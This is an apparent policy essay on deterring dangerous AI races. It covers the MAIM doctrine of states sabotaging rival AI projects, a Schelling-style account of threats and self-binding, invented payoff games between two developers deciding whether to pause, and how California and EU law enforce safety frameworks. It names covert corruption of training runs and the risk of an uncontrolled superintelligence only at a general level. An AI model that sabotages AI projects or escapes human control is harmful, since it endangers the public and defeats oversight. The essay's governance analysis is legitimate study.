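|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the project has got | Nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupts a training run or damages equipment | Somebody objects to the project and can reach it |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the project's computers | The attacker is willing to take the blame |
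| Physical attack | Hits data centres with missiles or drones | The attacker would rather risk war than let the project succeed |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI | The attacker is prepared to fight a war over this |

Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival, because a company whose training run fails for no visible reason may blame its own engineers and start again, without learning that it crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because expecting sabotage makes a project less attractive, which is plausible as a general deterrent.

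### How much of this is brinkmanship

MAIM clearly meets the first of the five conditions, because its purpose is to change what a rival does. It also meets the fourth, because neither government knows how much risk the other would accept to win the race or to stop it.

Whether the threat meets the second condition, a disaster that strikes both sides, depends on which step the state takes. A ruined training run hurts only its owner, but a war or a superintelligence that nobody controls would hurt both sides. The danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence also makes the threat more believable than the one made by Schelling's man, who threatens to blow himself up over a window, because a frightened state might prefer sabotage to waiting.

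*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show how waiting differs in the nuclear case. A state that launches a nuclear first strike gains V if it disarms its rival, which has probability π. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs D. It pays I for the attack either way, so it breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. The prize therefore has to be worth at least

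V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike works half the time, and 910 when it works one time in ten. Reliable retaliation makes waiting the safer choice. Waiting is not similarly safe in a race to powerful AI, because the loser is dominated if the winner controls its AI and ruined along with the winner if the winner doesn't. MAIM can be understood as a substitute for the missing retaliation, since sabotage lowers the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds.

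On the third condition, the risk does rise in steps, but the threatening state chooses each step deliberately. The part of the risk it does not control comes from bad intelligence, the targeted state's response and the AI itself.

The fifth condition fits least well. A government can order a project to stop, but its rival cannot easily verify that the project has stopped, and the researchers keep what they have learned. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that wary states are unlikely to agree to voluntary halts without a robust way to detect cheating. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections.

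### Knowing when the line has been crossed

MAIM requires each state to watch the other's AI projects closely, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why this would be difficult:

- The things that are easiest to count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors.
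- A breakthrough may come and go before a rival notices it.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work.
- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, so the monitoring may itself cause a crisis.

A state that misjudges a rival's progress may miss a real breakthrough and lose everything, or attack over one that hasn't happened. Arnold fears that each side will decide to strike first because it expects the other to.

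Even a low rate of false alarms would be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly concluding that the other has started a recursion. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side is about 77 per cent. This risk is a good argument for having a ladder, because a mistaken act of covert sabotage does far less harm than a mistaken missile strike.

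Even perfect intelligence about a rival's project would not settle what counts as crossing the line. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a response. Later events support their argument. OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays, which was 3.1 in September 2026, can keep rising without passing any obvious line. A Chinese official trying to decide when AI research had become "fully autonomous" would have trouble saying whether the threshold was a ratio of 3, 30 or 300.

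Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. A vague line is less useful for AI projects, however, because the two sides may also disagree about what has happened, whereas everybody would notice if the American power grid went down.

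Hendrycks has been reluctant to name an automatic trigger. In a Lawfare interview, Kevin Frazier suggested that superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons alone would be enough to set off MAIM, and Hendrycks answered, "It would depend."

### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and can restore a copy saved before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which continued more slowly.

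If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects the project to let it rule the world will probably accept the delay. The threatening state might then have to threaten targets other than AI. Abecassis describes this as moving from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which does enough harm to outweigh the gain even if the act succeeds. Threats of punishment are usually more dangerous than threats of denial.

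Defenders of MAIM reply that it would still be useful if it failed to prevent superintelligence, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose safer methods if the threats focused on the riskiest ones. This is reasonable, but it only supports the claim that MAIM would make a race slower and more expensive, which is weaker than the claim that it would persuade states not to race.

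Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), keeping such attacks possible requires security good enough to keep out terrorists and other private groups, but poor enough for a rival government to get in.

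### The risk of war

Any of these attacks might start a war between nuclear powers, and fear of that war could deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. China's leaders might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and American leaders might think a Chinese threat was a bluff.

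Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the basic threat isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had warned in an earlier commentary of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

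Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and say that critics should not judge it by the standards of MAD. They also argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself. States would be tempted to attack a threatening AI project even without a doctrine, so they favor agreed steps, communication and inspections. They are right about the temptation, but a public doctrine could strengthen it by giving each government a reason to prepare attacks and to assume that the other is doing the same.

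More recent proposals from RAND put less weight on threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that another RAND paper recommends that the United States keep its options open, partly by building tools to see what foreign AI can do and to verify agreements.

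This approach works well if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. But if recursive self-improvement gave one side a sudden and lasting lead, nobody could stop that side if its AI industry were resilient. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the other were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

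Iran has already attacked data centres, striking Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 during its war with the United States and Israel. Jeremy Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, counted two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and reported disruption to banking and payments. According to an article from Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it is less certain that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans but failed.

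On 3 April, an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The threat depended on American military action, not on what OpenAI's models could do. Iran's attacks weaken the idea that data centres are off limits, but because they struck countries without nuclear weapons, they are little evidence of whether China or the United States would dare to hit the other's.

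### What a rival could do with published thresholds

The MAIM debate is about what states should say to each other and mostly doesn't cover the thresholds that companies publish for their own use. The effect of those thresholds in a world where states threaten each other's AI projects therefore has to be inferred.

A company's threshold could easily double as a rival's red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a red line against training a model with a certain advanced level of cyber ability, which is close to OpenAI's Critical threshold. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out this level in Astra, it also told every foreign intelligence service. China's seems to have been interested in the subject, as *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that in September the country's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks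 to Chinese infrastructure.

An announcement like OpenAI's might calm a rival by showing that the company is testing for danger and is willing to stop some of its work. It may also be more accurate than anything spies could find out. But the rival has to trust the company's tests. Later that month, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for the tests.

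Safeguards would also only partly reassure a rival, because they mainly address misuse and loss of control. A Chinese general who fears American domination would take little comfort in a powerful model being firmly under American control. The general might worry more once the safeguards were finished, because the company would then resume work. A pause to build them could therefore look like the last good opportunity for sabotage.

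A company that keeps its promise to secure a dangerous model could also alarm a foreign government and leave it with fewer options short of an open attack. The strongest protections that companies have considered for model weights are meant to keep out state hackers, who would carry out the lower steps of the MAIM ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

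If companies expected sabotage after announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, they would have a new reason to keep quiet or to rate the model one level lower. They could partly avoid this by giving the details to their own government and to outside evaluators before telling the public. Rivals would then be less likely to learn of the crossing right away, but a suspicious rival would have less evidence that the company had stopped.

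## Why a self-imposed trigger is not a threat

Whether a capability threshold is part of a threat depends on who acts when a model crosses it. A developer that has said it will stop until it has better safeguards is planning its own conduct, whereas a foreign government that has said it will sabotage the project is making a threat.

### What counts as success

In a set of notes on deterrence in *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) explains that a threat burdens its maker only if it fails, while a promise does so only if it works. A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centres hopes never to send the bombers, because having to send them would mean the threat had failed.

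An if-then commitment burdens the developer when it succeeds. It works when a model crosses the threshold and the developer adds the safeguards, which takes engineering time, computing power and perhaps months of delay. The commitment fails if the developer carries on as before.

The promise to pause is a partial exception. It helped get Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards finished on time, apparently without a pause, just as a successful threat works without being carried out. But Anthropic was putting pressure on its own staff, so the promise would have worked just as well if no competitor had ever read the policy.

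A threat and an if-then commitment also differ when the condition is met. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer has a purpose, and both sides would like a way out of it. An if-then commitment becomes useful when a model crosses the developer's threshold, and although the developer may then want a way out, the people whom the safeguards protect do not.

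Schelling also distinguishes threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. Much of what AI developers tell each other about competition is at most a warning that they will continue if the others do.

### Giving up the opposite option

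A state on the brink and a developer writing a safety policy may both give up a choice in advance, but they give up opposite choices. In Slantchev's example, two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. Each state gets 0 if neither escalates and −5 if both do. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the equilibrium Slantchev considers the most reasonable prediction, each state escalates with probability 1/5 and gets −0.2 on average.

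Now suppose one state makes it impossible for itself to back down, and its rival sees this. The rival has to choose between −1 for backing down and −5 for standing firm, so it backs down, and the first state gets 1.

If the state had instead made it impossible for itself to escalate, its rival could have escalated safely, and the state's payoff would have been −1. An if-then commitment is similar because the developer gives up the option of continuing. This is a poor way to win a game of chicken, so a developer that makes such a commitment must either have some other aim or think it is playing a different game.

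False alarms also matter less for a developer. Strategists like automatic threats because they are easier to believe, but Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a falling satellite. If the response is fully automatic, that false alarm starts a war. The American air force therefore had its bombers fly to holding points outside Soviet territory in a crisis and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so that planes with a broken radio would return home.

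An automatic pause errs on the safe side. If a faulty test triggers it, the company loses a few weeks of work, corrects the test and resumes. A long pause might let less careful companies take the lead, as Anthropic fears, but a false alarm of a few weeks rarely would. In this respect, an AI developer has a better case for automatic triggers than a nuclear power does, although Anthropic has moved away from such triggers.

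### Holding the key to your own chains

Schelling (1982) later wrote, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, about people who try to control themselves, knowing that they will want something different when the time comes. He says he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he will want to stay up for the late film.

A developer that expects commercial pressure is in a similar position. A promise that its managers make when the pressure is low protects the company from decisions the same managers might make in the weeks before a launch.

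Such a promise is hard to make binding. Schelling observes that the law lets people bind themselves to others but not to themselves. A promise needs a recipient, who can release the person who made it. If a man promises himself never to smoke, he can let himself off whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling calls this kind of promise a vow. Even if the law enforced vows, somebody would need a reason to complain when a person broke one. A lender will pursue a borrower who doesn't pay, but nobody has much interest in whether a man does the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast.

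A published safety policy starts out much like a vow, since the company that wrote it can change it. Removing discretion from the trigger does not solve this problem, because a company that names an exact test score can still change the score the following week. Anthropic amended thresholds as its models approached them. The American troops who served as a trip wire in Europe were a firmer commitment, because a president could not have moved them out of the way once an attack had begun.

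The usual model of self-binding is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast within earshot of the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains why he changed his mind about applying the story to constitutions. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

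The ropes would not have held Ulysses for long if his crew had obeyed him when he begged them to let him go. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compares the crew to judges whom a king has told to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. In both cases, self-binding depends on people who will disobey the person who appointed them.

The closest thing an AI company has to this crew is a board, trust or regulator that can refuse an amendment. The parallel is not very close, because the rowers could not hear the song, while a company's directors and staff hear about the same competitors and revenue as its chief executive and may be just as tempted.

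Seip's remark also suggests some caution about companies that ask for laws to slow everyone down. Such a law would bind a company's competitors too, so the company would give up much less than if it promised to stop alone. Supporting the law is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than stopping first, though that is not a reason to reject the law, since a shared rule may be the only kind that works.

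Even a perfectly binding promise would have a drawback, because the person who made it might later have a good reason to change his mind. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a penalty if he smokes, and who then learns that he is terminally ill or that someone has invented harmless tobacco. Any procedure that releases him for a good reason might also release him when he merely craves a cigarette. A developer has the same difficulty when it decides, just before a launch, that it put a threshold in the wrong place.

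Delay is a partial answer. Schelling notes that legislatures guard against hasty decisions with rules such as requiring two readings of a bill, which stop impulses that fade during the wait. A developer could likewise rule that any weakening of its safety policy takes effect 90 days after publication. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, and such a rule would have kept the old standard in force for the launch. A change based on a real discovery would still go through, though the company might lose some time.

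### Two developers and four games

Whether a promise also helps with competitors depends on which game the developers are playing. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, two developers each have a model close to a dangerous threshold. Each can continue training or pause until its safeguards are ready.

- A developer that continues alone gains a lead worth W = 6.
- A developer that pauses alone loses L = 6.
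- A disaster costs each of them D = 100. Its probability is p₁ if one developer continues, p₂ if both do, and zero if both pause.

If both continue, neither gains a lead, and each can expect −p₂·D. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one continues, it can expect W − p₁·D, and the developer that pauses can expect −L − p₁·D, because it shares the danger without getting the lead.

Suppose that a developer knows its rival will pause. It compares W − p₁·D with 0, so it does better to continue if

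W > p₁·D.

If it knows that its rival will continue, it compares −L − p₁·D with −p₂·D, so it does better to pause if

L < (p₂ − p₁)·D.

The difference p₂ − p₁ is the developer's marginal risk. The four pairs of probabilities in the table give four different games.

| p₁, p₂ | p₁·D (compare W = 6) | (p₂ − p₁)·D (compare L = 6) | Continue alone | Pause alone | Both continue | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
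| 4%, 16% | 4 | 12 | 2 | −10 | −16 | Chicken |
| 4%, 8% | 4 | 4 | 2 | −10 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8%, 12% | 8 | 4 | −2 | −14 | −12 | Assurance game |
| 8%, 16% | 8 | 8 | −2 | −14 | −16 | Pausing is always best |

Adding just four percentage points to both risks turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster to within four points, so two sensible developers could easily disagree about which game they are in.

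Suppose one developer tells the other, "If you pause, I will pause, and if you continue, I will continue." The other will believe each half of this statement without further proof only if the speaker would want to carry it out when the time came. The two tests show when the speaker would want to.

| Game | "If you pause, I will pause" | "If you continue, I will continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Needs enforcement | A threat |
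| Prisoner's dilemma | Needs enforcement | A warning |
| Assurance game | Believable as it stands | A warning |
| Pausing is always best | Believable as it stands | A threat, but an unnecessary one |

In a game of chicken, neither the threat nor the promise is easy to believe. If its rival continues, a developer would rather pause and get −10 than continue too and get −16, so it would need something like brinkmanship to make its threat to continue work. An unconditional promise to pause would be believable if the developer could bind itself, but the rival would then continue and get 2. Even so, both developers would do better than if both continued.

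In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer can easily believe that the other will continue if it does, but each would break a promise to pause once the other had paused. Inspections alone cannot fix this, because inspectors would only confirm that the promise-breaker was gaining from it. A penalty can make pausing the best choice for both developers. With a fine of 3 for continuing, a developer that continues alone gets −1 instead of 2, and one that continues alongside its rival gets −11, which is worse than the −10 it would get by pausing while the rival continued.

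In the assurance game, developers need only good information to cooperate. A developer gains 2 by pausing if its rival pauses too and loses 2 by pausing if its rival continues, so it should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. Embedded evaluators could help provide that information. An unconditional promise to pause would also work, since a rival that believed the promise would want to pause as well. Promises that depend on proof about competitors, like those in Anthropic's 2026 policy, are riskier, because two developers that each wait for the other may both continue.

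If pausing is always a company's best choice, the company does not need to promise a rival anything, but it may need to make a promise to itself. Managers under pressure might persuade themselves that p₁ is 4 per cent when it is 8 per cent, and would then think they were playing chicken. An if-then commitment that the company made earlier, under less pressure, could stop them from acting on that mistake.

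In this very simple model, both developers are identical and choose only once, whereas real companies can watch and respond to each other, which can make cooperation easier. The model also leaves out any third developer, who could keep the danger high after the other two had paused. The risk does not rise daily as it does in the model of the missile crisis, so neither side can learn by waiting how much risk the other will bear. Finally, the developers do not build safeguards, although the point of an if-then commitment is to use the pause to lower p₁ and p₂.

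The largest omission is harm to the public, since D covers only the developers' losses from a disaster. If the public would lose 10,000 in a disaster, a 4 per cent risk means an average public loss of 400, while the developer that took the risk would gain a lead worth 6. The table therefore shows what companies would choose in their own interest, and a government might reasonably want them to pause in all four games.

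### Commitments that other people read

These commitments are more than a form of self-control, because developers publish them and other people respond. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They would not expect the same reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model anyway.

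Anthropic's pause can influence competitors, but not in the way a threat does. A threat is meant to leave a rival worse off for ignoring it, whereas a competitor that ignores the pause gets a chance to catch up. The pause can influence competitors by giving them evidence of danger. In the example, a developer that thinks it is playing chicken will prefer to pause, whatever its rival does, if it learns that p₁ is 8 per cent instead of 4.

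Publishing a commitment also helps with self-control. Schelling describes friends who count a dieter's calories or bet on whether someone will give up cigarettes, and he finds such group pressure impressive. Employees and outside critics can do something similar for an AI company. They cannot stop it from amending its policy, but they can make the change embarrassing, as the journalist Garrison Lovely did when he noticed that Anthropic had dropped a promise.

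A harder objection is that the race between developers may itself be brinkmanship, even if the trigger is not. Each company that continues exposes its competitors to a danger it does not fully control, and each would like the others to drop out. A company might even give up its option to stop without meaning to, by borrowing so much against future models that it could no longer afford to.

The danger in this race, however, is mostly a by-product, whereas the man who rocks Schelling's boat needs his companion to be afraid. AI executives have talked openly about danger in 2026, but mostly to argue for shared rules. In the statements discussed so far, no company tells a particular competitor to stop or both will face disaster. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, frightening a rival wouldn't work unless the rival became frightened enough to turn the game into chicken.

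The clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival is careless come closest to a threat. They rest on an argument from marginal risk, which in the example is the claim that (p₂ − p₁)·D is smaller than L. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game but not in chicken. A developer that sincerely makes this argument is warning of what it would want to do anyway. It would be making a threat only if it privately thought that lowering its safeguards too would be worse than falling behind.

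### When the law enforces the policy

California law now makes large AI developers answerable to the state for their safety promises. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires every "large frontier developer" to write and publish a safety framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies measures to reduce that risk. The developer must also carry out and comply with the framework.

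If it does not, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes certain false statements. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

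The law also gives the state some of the information it needs to enforce these promises. According to the National Law Review, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot use them to check on companies. Employees can also provide information, and the law requires protections for whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

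This partly solves Schelling's problem with vows. The attorney general has a reason to enforce the promise, and the company cannot escape a penalty by deciding that the promise no longer suits it. But the company still writes the promise and can rewrite it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *California SB 53*, a developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days. This requirement gives the public notice of a change but does not keep the old rule in force during those 30 days.

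The law therefore mainly punishes a company for breaking its current policy, and leaves it free to adopt a weaker one openly. The law would have had little bearing on Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause, because Anthropic published and explained the new policy. It could matter a great deal if a company quietly skipped a test or released a model without the promised safeguards.

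Vague wording also limits what the law can do. PolicyRisk notes that the law bars developers from misstating their compliance but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If a threshold depends on whether a model gives "substantial" help, a company can often defend either answer. A legal penalty may even encourage companies to choose vague words, since a court can more easily tell when a precise promise has been broken.

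Companies may also be able to choose which of their promises the law covers. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI also has a separate document. If a court treats only these documents as the required framework, Anthropic and OpenAI might face no penalty under this law for breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework.

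Another weakness is that the penalty is small. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both developers prefer to pause only if the fine is greater than 2, which is a third of the value of the lead. If the lead were worth $600 million, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, which is equivalent to more than 200 violations at California's maximum. For a large developer, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

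The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice explains how. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office, and proceed with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. As in California, the developer has a large part in setting the standard.

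Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is enough to change the result in the example, provided the company expects the EU to impose it.

A fine is a threat in the ordinary sense, because a government uses it to change a developer's conduct and hopes not to collect it. But the government would lose little by carrying out the threat. It can make the threat believable by suing companies that break the rules, without first putting itself in danger.
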